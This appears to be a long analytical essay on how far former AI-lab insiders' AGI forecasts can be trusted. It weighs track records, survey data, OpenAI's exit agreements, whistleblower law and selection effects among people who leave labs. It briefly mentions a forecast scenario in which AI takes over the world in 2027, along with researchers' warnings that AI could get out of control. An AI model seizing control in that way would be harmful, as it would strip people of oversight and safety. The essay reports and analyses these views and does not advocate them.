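Kokotajlo's admirers have sometimes overstated his record. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Scott Alexander wrote "He got it all right", before conceding several exceptions. His hit rate of 54% isn't obviously exceptional. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists 59 forecasts that the report's team made a year ahead between 2018 and 2024, 31 (53%) of which came true. Kokotajlo had the harder task of forecasting up to three years ahead, but the State of AI team deliberately picks unlikely events, while his 35 predictions include safer ones such as "The hype is building" for 2022.

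Still, few people in 2021 described the following years nearly as well. The post is good evidence of his judgement but not of inside knowledge, because he wrote it at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, before he joined OpenAI. In a later comment on the post, he said his timelines had since shortened somewhat, mostly because of public information rather than what he had seen at the company.

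He has also gone from underestimating the pace of progress to overestimating it. The evaluation found the 2021 post too cautious about what AI would be able to do, while AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In late 2016, while working at Google, Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years (by 2021), but added that it might take ten (until late 2026).

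Hospitals have kept hiring radiologists. American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025. In May of that year, the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had been thinking only of image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

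This is a reasonable distinction. AI systems have become very good at finding certain problems in certain kinds of scan, roughly as he expected. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. If AI helps them read scans faster, hospitals may order more scans.

However, Hinton had advised people to stop training for the job, which only made sense if reading images was most of it. An AGI forecast can fail in the same way if the forecaster assumes that AI that does well on tests can do whole jobs. One failed forecast is a small sample, and Hinton has since given much wider ranges. But it is his clearest prediction whose date has passed, and he made it with great confidence while working at a leading AI company.

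### From near-term hits to a date for AGI

Kokotajlo's success would strongly support his early AGI date if people with later dates had expected something different from 2022 to 2026. But in his later comment, he wrote that many readers who expected AGI to take more than 20 years had probably found the story about right. If so, its accuracy does little to show which side is correct.

He argued that these readers had missed where the story was heading, since AI took over the world in his unfinished chapter for 2027. He may be right, but he never published that chapter, which would have shown how his forecast differed from theirs, and 2027 hasn't arrived yet.

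The years after 2026 may also be harder to predict. Kokotajlo told Collier that the 2021 story covered the steps from models that predict text to models that hold conversations, reason in writing and act as agents. *AI 2027* depends on several more steps, including large organisations of agents, models that keep learning while they work, new architectures and an intelligence explosion. A forecaster with an 80% chance of getting each step roughly right has a 41% chance of getting four right and a 17% chance of getting eight right.

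Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 survey respondents' forecasts for 2025 with the results. This gives some direct evidence on whether people who forecast near-term progress well tend to have short timelines. Respondents who expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030 made more aggressive predictions about benchmarks than those who expected it later, but were about as accurate. Those with later timelines did slightly better, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

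Two forecasters can have the same near-term record but give AGI dates 20 years apart. For example, both might correctly predict that models will score 90% on a programming test next year, but disagree about whether such a score brings AGI closer.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate prediction). According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. This evidence is indirect because the risk questions weren't about AGI dates, but it suggests that good short-run forecasters don't all share one view of the distant future.

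The forecasters people hear about may also be mostly lucky ones. Suppose 1,000 people each make five yes-or-no predictions about AI. Fifty of them have real skill and are right 80% of the time, and the other 950 are guessing. About 16 of the skilled forecasters and 30 of the guessers will get all five right. If journalists then interview everyone with a perfect record, nearly two thirds of their interviewees will be guessers, and the group will be right only about 61% of the time on its next prediction.

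Luck is a less convincing explanation for Kokotajlo's record because he made 35 predictions and hardly anyone else published a comparable story in 2021. He challenged future critics to write their own. But many of the 35 predictions follow from a single idea, that larger language models would keep improving and people would pay to use them, so anyone who was right about that would also get many of the predictions right.

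Accounts of track records also tend to leave out people whose early dates proved wrong. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, was too optimistic about AGI arriving by now, as were a few others at the two companies. He added that such people are clearly outnumbered by those who dismissed AGI for years as science fiction. That is a fair point against the sceptics, but someone deciding how far to trust an insider's early date needs to know how other insiders' early dates turned out, and these are some of the few that have already passed.

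Kokotajlo also counted Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, among the people who had been most right, because Legg was already expecting AGI in the late 2020s back in the 2000s. Legg foresaw a great deal of progress, but AGI hasn't arrived, so it is too early to say whether he got the date right.

### What other groups expect

Other groups mostly give later dates than the former insiders, but they are forecasting different things. The figures below for Metaculus, a forecasting website, come from its list of AGI questions in July 2026, and the summaries of its tests are simplified.

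| Group | When they answered | 50% date | What AI has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April to May 2026 | 2050, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | Beat the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | April to May 2026 | 2047, on the same condition | The same |
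| AI Impacts survey of researchers | December 2024 | 2042 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people, without help |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | July 2026 | October 2032 | Pass a long Turing test, broad exams and a programming test, and assemble a model car |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | August 2028 | Pass a Turing test, a language test and a school maths exam, and learn an old video game |
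| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | November 2028 | Match or beat the best specialists in almost every kind of mental work |

Metaculus users give the earliest dates of these groups, and their tests are easier in one important respect, because none requires AI to run a project for months or hold a job. The test for "general AI" does require skilled robot hands, which neither Kokotajlo nor the Forecasting Research Institute requires, so a model could automate most office work and still fail it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, also criticizes this definition. The review put the Metaculus median at 2033 in February 2026, so the forecast had hardly moved by July.

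Different definitions of AGI explain much of the gap between some former insiders' forecasts and those of other forecasters. Aschenbrenner's 2027 forecast required AI to do only the job of an AI researcher, which is one of the hundreds of occupations in the Forecasting Research Institute's test, so his forecast and the panel's forecast of 2050 could both be right.

Differences in definition can't explain the gap between Kokotajlo and the panel. He requires AI to match the best specialists, while the panel requires it to beat only the 90th percentile. His test is therefore harder on quality, so his date should be later than the panel's, but it is more than 20 years earlier. The panel gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, or about 20% after allowing for the condition attached to its forecast. Kokotajlo gave better-than-even odds of AGI by 2028.

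Other differences between the questions explain part of the gap. Kokotajlo's team assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while the panel has to allow for delays from laws, wars and cautious companies. The panel is also forecasting when most of its members will agree that AGI exists, which they might not do until years after it arrives. But these delays would have to be very long to add up to two decades, so most of the disagreement is probably about how fast AI will improve.

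Two surveys show how much AGI forecasts depend on who answers. The survey that Epoch AI analysed and the one by AI Impacts used the same definition of AGI and collected answers at around the same time. Half of the respondents in the first expected AGI by 2030, while in the AI Impacts survey the corresponding year was 2042. Neither group is a fair sample of people who know about AI. Most respondents to the first survey found it through the newsletter and Twitter posts of AI Digest, a site that follows AI progress closely, and three quarters gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading venues, and only about 10% replied, according to Portfolio.

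Researchers at frontier labs may be closer to the first group. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the labs. This is weak evidence because the sample is small. If the pattern holds, former insiders give early dates partly because they share their old colleagues' views, but an outsider can't infer from this which group is right.

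Under a loose definition of AGI, even ordinary researchers give timelines close to those of the former insiders. In the October 2026 poll reported by Playtech, 22% of respondents said AGI already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it within three to five, for a total of about two thirds by 2031. Yet just over half said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so some respondents must either expect one soon or not have considered their answers carefully.

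### How the other groups have done

Forecasters in surveys and panels have also made serious mistakes, mostly by underestimating AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

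The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their errors about AI therefore seem to come from something specific to AI, rather than from pessimism about all new technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel repeated the mistake. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, a real improvement but of only a few problems over earlier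 models, which had solved one each and three between them.

The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizons also look slow. In spring 2026, the median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings. Even at seven months per doubling, the slower of METR's two trends, that would happen by about March 2027.

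People who follow AI closely for a living have also made forecasts that were too conservative. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its author's January forecast of how long the tasks AI could do would be by the end of the year. By early March, the forecast already looked too low. Respondents with short timelines in Epoch AI's analysis made the same error. As a group, the survey's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, and the total was $30.4 billion. However, they overestimated public concern about AI and were slightly too optimistic about one programming benchmark.

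AI researchers' forecasts have also changed quickly. In the 2016 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2061, and in 2022 that date was still 2059. It moved to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in the next survey, in December 2024. A date that moves 17 years in two surveys isn't a stable standard for judging other forecasters, and the December 2024 answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

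These mistakes are a good reason to think that 2050 is too late, but they don't show by how much. The panel might be underestimating AI in general, as the AI companies' revenue suggests, in which case its AGI date should be much earlier. Or it might be right that office work is much harder to automate than tests, as Hinton's experience with radiology suggests, in which case faster progress on tests should move the date only a little.

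The tournament also offers some support for the former insiders' methods. Individual forecasters, including superforecasters, failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo also rely heavily on extending trends, although both have to use their own judgement for the last step to AGI.

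## Contracts, equity and whistleblower law: how free former staff are to speak

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner base their dates mostly on public trends. They may have no better evidence, or they may not be allowed to publish it. Two kinds of contract limit what former staff can say. Non-disparagement agreements ban criticism of the company, even if it is true and reveals nothing private, while confidentiality agreements ban disclosure of private information, even by people who don't criticize the company. OpenAI dropped its usual non-disparagement terms in May 2024, but it still expects former staff to keep its secrets.

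### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox made the restrictions public in May 2024. In a passage from her first article that Willison quotes, she wrote that OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for life, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned by working there long enough. That equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

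The agreement didn't directly stop anyone from forecasting AGI. Someone who had signed it could say that AGI would arrive by 2027, but not that OpenAI was unprepared for it. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who never criticised OpenAI was satisfied or had signed away the right to complain.

Sam Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to equity, but Vox then published leaked company documents that made this harder to believe. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman may have signed without reading the relevant clause, but the threat was clearly official policy. The blogger Hasnain quotes Vox's account of a letter telling departing staff with vested equity that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep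 it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the letter. He told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, which gave people much less than 60 days to decide. The company that handled OpenAI's equity also had broad powers, under its own papers, to take equity back or stop former staff from selling it. A court might have refused to enforce the ban on criticism, since a contract normally requires each side to give something and OpenAI was offering people equity they had already earned. But few people would want to risk their savings to test this in court.

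Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, the threat could keep people quiet. An employee with $2 million in equity who thinks there is a 10% chance of losing it by refusing to sign faces an expected loss of $200,000.

Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his vested equity at nearly $2 million, and he has said it made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, so he seems to have kept the equity. That June he accused the company of "recklessly racing" to build AGI, in a New York Times interview quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The agreement would have banned that remark, but probably not his forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2027.

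OpenAI said it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. It also said it was telling former staff that their vested equity was safe and that it was releasing them from the ban, according to Best of AI, a site that summarises news articles. The release did not cover agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

### What a former researcher can say about an unreleased model

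Suppose a researcher leaves a lab in December 2026, having signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement but no ban on criticism. She makes five claims on a podcast. The details would depend on her contract and on state law, but the likely answers are as follows:

| What she says | Can she say it publicly? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I expect AGI by 2028." | Yes | This is her own opinion. |
| "The company is moving too fast." | Yes | This is criticism, and it reveals nothing private. |
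| "Most of my team expects AGI by 2028 too." | Unclear | Her contract may treat internal discussions as confidential. |
| "The model in training finishes 70% of our week-long test projects. The last one finished 30%." | No | These are unreleased results. |
| "It improved because of a new training method," which she then describes. | No | The method is probably a trade secret. |

The test results would help a listener most, because other forecasters could compare them with public trends. Without them, a listener couldn't tell her "2028" from the hunch of someone else who left the same lab. She could say that her forecast moved earlier while she worked there, but that might only reflect her colleagues' excitement. If the company later published the results, she could discuss them freely, but by then outsiders would have them too.

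Her position changes if the tests also revealed that the company was breaking the law. US trade-secret law protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation. She could then give the relevant results to an investigator, but not to the podcast's listeners. A score of 70% isn't evidence of a crime, so on its own it wouldn't be protected even if she disclosed it in confidence.

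### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 suggests that a lab may treat even its own planning date for AGI as confidential. He told Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI and shared it with three outside researchers for comments. He said such sharing was normal at OpenAI and that he had first removed anything sensitive. He also said that when he asked what he had leaked, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He considered the line harmless because OpenAI had already announced a four-year goal for his team in July 2023.

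He also said he had sent board members a memo calling OpenAI's security inadequate, and that the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI's position was that he had leaked information. A spokesperson said the concerns he raised internally, including with the board, did not lead to his departure. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the document and the company's records.

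If Aschenbrenner's account is right, a former employee who can say "I expect AGI by 2028" may not be free to say "OpenAI is planning for AGI by 2028". Outsiders would learn more from the second statement about what the company's leaders take seriously. But a planning date is not a median forecast, because a careful company might prepare for AGI in 2028 even if it thought the chance was only 20%.

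### Why whistleblower law doesn't cover a forecast

*A Right to Warn* objected that ordinary whistleblower laws cover lawbreaking but not unregulated risks. California, for example, has long protected employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a manager. Such a law doesn't cover a forecast of AGI by 2028, and it covers a warning about catastrophe only if the company is breaking a rule about that danger.

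California narrowed the gap with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. It bans frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger doesn't have to involve lawbreaking. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report such dangers internally.

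The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and the definition doesn't mention former staff. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law covers only reports made to the authorities or within the company, so it doesn't protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper.

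A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger". They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers or colleagues who can act on the problem. No contract could waive these rights. An employee who won a case under the bill could get their job back, with double back pay and damages.

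Aschenbrenner's case shows how the bill might work. The bill defines a security weakness as one that could let anyone, including a foreign power, acquire advanced AI, which is close to what he says his memo was about. If the bill had been law in 2024, he could have complained to the Department of Labor. Under its burden of proof, which comes from aviation law, he would have had to show that the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway, for example for sharing the other document.

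That burden matters because employees rarely have direct proof of retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right, and neither do colleagues deciding whether to raise their own concerns.

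The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still not law in December 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

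A House version had been in committee since May 2025 without a markup session to amend and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Both versions will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill that would protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

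Even if the federal bill passed, it would do little to help former insiders explain their AGI forecasts to the public. A researcher could send Congress internal test results that revealed a specific danger, and a committee might hold a hearing about them. But the bill doesn't cover public statements, and results that only suggest fast progress might not reveal a specific danger.

### Lost equity as evidence of sincerity

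Giving up money for the freedom to speak is good evidence of honesty, because someone who doesn't believe what he is saying has little reason to pay for the right to say it. Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence even though he eventually kept his equity, because when he refused, OpenAI's own papers for departing staff gave him reason to expect that he would lose all of it.

His short timeline complicates this slightly, because someone who expects AI to transform the economy soon may care less about money, a problem that also affects bets on AGI. But if OpenAI built AGI, its equity might become enormously valuable. Either way, he was risking most of his family's wealth.

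Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, giving up equity that would have begun to vest at six months, whereas Kokotajlo risked equity he had already earned. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could gain from rising AI valuations. This doesn't make him insincere, particularly as the slowdown he wants could reduce OpenAI's value.

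Axios called him a whistleblower, but he told the site that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that competition would force the company to cut corners in the future. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would clearly protect that kind of warning, because the warning doesn't identify a specific danger the company has failed to deal with.

In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. This is mainly a claim about his colleagues' beliefs, which he was in a decent position to know after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science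 at Anthropic and had not resigned, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger's agreement supports the claim better than Coxon's lost equity does, because it comes from another person with direct knowledge, but it is still evidence of what developers believe and doesn't show that they are right.

Evidence that a forecaster is sincere may add only a little to the credibility of his forecast. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a former insider honestly believes his forecast of AGI by 2028. The reader would give AGI by 2028 a 30% chance if the insider is honest, because well-informed people are often wrong about such dates, and a 10% chance if he is making it up. The reader's overall estimate is therefore 26%. If the insider then gives up $2 million and the reader becomes 98% sure that he is honest, the estimate rises to about 30%. No further sacrifice could raise it above 30% unless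 the reader also had a reason to think that honest insiders are right more often.

Because leaving put their savings at risk, Kokotajlo and Coxon probably thought carefully about that decision, but they weren't betting on when AGI would arrive. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to criticise a company he no longer trusted, and he could have made the same choice if he had expected AGI in 2040. He won't lose any equity if 2027 passes without AGI, whereas Brundage will have to pay $20,000 to charity if he loses his bet with Marcus.

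## Whether those who leave and speak hold unusual views

Kokotajlo and Coxon put equity at risk, which is good evidence that they meant what they said, but it doesn't show whether their colleagues agreed. Outsiders can treat a former insider's AGI date as evidence of what many well-informed people think only if it is typical of the lab, rather than one person's view that was always unusual there.

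Many former insiders may give early dates for AGI because most lab staff expect it soon, and those who leave differ only in being free to say so. In that case, staff with short timelines are no more likely than their colleagues to leave and speak, and the speakers are a fair sample of the lab. Alternatively, the speakers may be unrepresentative because of a selection effect, in which staff with short timelines are more likely to leave, speak afterwards and find an audience.

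A hypothetical lab has 1,000 staff, 100 of whom expect AGI within three years. If 10% of those 100 leave and speak in public, but only 1% of the other 900 do, there will be 10 speakers with short timelines and nine without. About 53% of the speakers would then hold a view that 10% of the staff hold. An outsider who assumed that everyone was equally likely to leave and speak would estimate that about 530 of the 1,000 staff expected AGI within three years.

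In general, the odds among speakers equal the odds among staff multiplied by the ratio of the two rates. In this example the odds among staff are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 10, which gives 10 to 9. An outsider can run the sum backwards from the 19 speakers, but only by guessing the ratio:

| How likely staff with short timelines are to leave and speak, compared with other staff | Share of staff with short timelines |
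|---|---|
| Half as likely | 69% |
| Equally likely | 53% |
| Twice as likely | 36% |
| Five times as likely | 18% |
| Ten times as likely | 10% |

Several modest differences could together make staff with short timelines ten times as likely as other staff to leave, speak publicly and get attention. They might be twice as likely to leave, twice as likely to speak once they have left, and two and a half times as likely to get attention when they do. They could also be less likely than other staff to do all three, because someone who expects AGI in three years has a strong reason to stay where people are building it.

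If employees who expect AGI early are more likely to leave and speak publicly, ten former insiders who all forecast 2027 are much weaker evidence than they appear. Their forecasts could still be right, since those who leave and speak might be the best-informed people at their labs.

### Who leaves

Leaving a lab is common. SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm that tracks technology careers, compared staff retention at AI companies. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) explains that this means the share of employees still at the company at the end of their second year. Retention was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. About a third of OpenAI's hires therefore left within two years, and very few of them have published an AGI timeline.

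Many people who leave a frontier lab go to a competitor. Fortune (2026), citing the data company Zeki, reports that of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% were still working for a frontier lab. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) gives some prominent examples from that summer, including Noam Shazeer, who left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who left Google for Anthropic. People who make these moves answer to a new employer and usually have new equity, so they have less reason to speak out than someone who quits the industry, as Coxon did.

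The best-known figure on who leaves comes from Kokotajlo, quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He said in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He described a slow and steady exodus during 2024, with people "individually giving up". If OpenAI staff in general left at a steady rate that removed a third of new hires in two years, about one in eight would leave in eight months. That would be about four of the 30, compared with the 14 or so who had left by Kokotajlo's count.

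This comparison is crude. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he presumably relied partly on friends who were still there, and 2024 was an unusual year in which OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team. SignalFire's figures don't separate safety researchers from other employees, and no lab publishes departures by role. But a gap of 14 to four is big enough that safety staff probably left faster than their colleagues.

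It is less clear what the high departure rate among safety researchers means for timelines. Kokotajlo suspected that the others who left shared his belief that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it, though he couldn't speak for all of them. Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment with Sutskever, gave a different reason for resigning. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which he could have objected to whether he expected AGI in 2027 or 2040. Nobody has published data on whether safety researchers have shorter timelines than the engineers who train the models. If they don't, their high departure rate would skew what former insiders say about safety, but not necessarily when they expect AGI.

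### Former researchers with later dates, or none

Some former insiders give much later dates. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left for the second time in 2024, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. The midpoint of Sutskever's range is also in the late 2030s.

Karpathy, Sutskever and Hinton, who were famous before they left, have mostly given later dates or wider ranges than Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Coxon, who were little known outside the field until they published a striking forecast or warning. A selection effect would produce this pattern, because journalists would have wanted the first three's opinions whatever they were, while an unknown engineer who thinks AGI is 15 years away gets no headlines. Six people are far too few to prove a selection effect, and established scientists may just be more cautious.

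Most of the well-publicised resignations since late 2024 did not include a date for AGI. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. According to *Departing OpenAI leader says no company is ready for AGI* (2024), he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He did not forecast that AI would soon surpass people until December. Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, wrote when he announced his departure in January 2025 that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development, but he named no year.

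Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 to write and study poetry. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes the phrase "world is in peril" from his resignation letter, but no AGI forecast. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, explained his own resignation in The Atlantic that autumn. Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* summarises his argument that OpenAI's culture of launching products and fixing problems later no longer suits such powerful systems. This argument doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive, and the summary includes no forecast.

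Coxon came closest to giving a date when he told the Wall Street Journal that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already", according to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* (2026). Like Saunders, who used the word "plausible", Coxon claimed only that something could happen, and his claim wasn't about AGI.

Of the four people who announced departures in 2025 and 2026, only Coxon named a near year, and it wasn't for AGI. The idea that people keep leaving the labs and predicting AGI by 2027 rests mainly on Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner, plus Saunders's 10% estimate. The other former employees' warnings are often alarming, but they don't predict AGI by 2027.

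### The same people before and after leaving

If staff keep short timelines to themselves while employed, their forecasts should become earlier, or appear for the first time, once they leave. Hinton's didn't, since he had already given a shorter timeline on television while at Google. Kokotajlo's median was the same soon after he joined OpenAI as after he resigned, although the first figure comes from his own later account.

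OpenAI co-founder John Schulman also gave his forecast before he left the company in 2024. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports that he said AGI would be possible in two to three years. He is an example of someone with a fairly short timeline who left one lab and went straight to another, Anthropic.

These three cases suggest that leaving a lab changes how freely people criticise it more than it changes their AGI forecasts. That fits the contracts, which banned criticism but probably not forecasts. However, Hinton and Schulman were senior enough to say what they liked, and a junior engineer might have been more careful. Most former insiders have no dated public forecast from before they left to compare with their later one.

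### What current staff expect

Toner's account of the labs in 2024 implied that dates around 2027 were a minority view. Anthropic provided much better evidence when it polled 1,334 of its staff between 9 and 12 August 2026 and compared their answers with those of 10,980 American adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of the staff expected AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. On average, the staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while American workers said 28%.

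None of the reported questions was about the date of AGI itself. The closest was about when AI will be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model. The median Anthropic employee expected this by the end of 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage. That is two years later than the date Kokotajlo gave in his Senate testimony, and the last 5% of the work may be the hardest, so the typical employee seems a little more cautious than he was. But the employee's view is far closer to Kokotajlo's than to the view of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

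This is the strongest evidence for a silent majority, at least at one company. A former Anthropic researcher who expects AI to take over most research by 2030 would hold the majority view there. One who expects AI to outperform people at nearly everything by 2027 would probably be in the minority, though the published answers aren't enough to confirm this.

One result of the poll raises doubts about how much staff learn from being inside, and the poll doesn't show that their forecasts are right. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* points out that employees and the public largely agree about what AI can already do. About a quarter of each group thought an existing system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten employees expected AI to manage this by 2027, compared with 38% of the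 public. TecnoAndroid argues that if access to the models explained the difference in forecasts, the two groups should disagree about the present too.

That argument has some force, but it assumes that insiders' advantage is knowing what a model can do today. Staff often try models before release and have watched several generations improve, so their advantage might be in judging how fast models are progressing. The agreement about the present could also be a coincidence, if members of the public who have barely used AI happen to guess the same answer as people who use it all day.

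Using AI regularly seems to explain part of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use it at work, 56% expected AI to be capable by 2030 of at least seven of eight tasks, which ranged from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery. The figure was 28% among people who had never used AI and 96% among Anthropic's staff. Regular users are still closer to non-users than to the staff, so something else must matter too. It could be the staff's access to unreleased models, the kind of person who works at Anthropic, or the fact that employees own shares in a company whose value depends on AI improving.

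There is no comparable recent poll from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and Anthropic's results may not apply to them. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" them.

### What people who stayed say

Coxon argued that his fears are widely shared but seldom voiced in public. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". *AI Companies and Designers Begging the Government to Force Them to Slow* (2026), a partisan PJ Media article, quotes his post at length. Outsiders can't verify private conversations, but they can look at whether current employees now say similar things in public.

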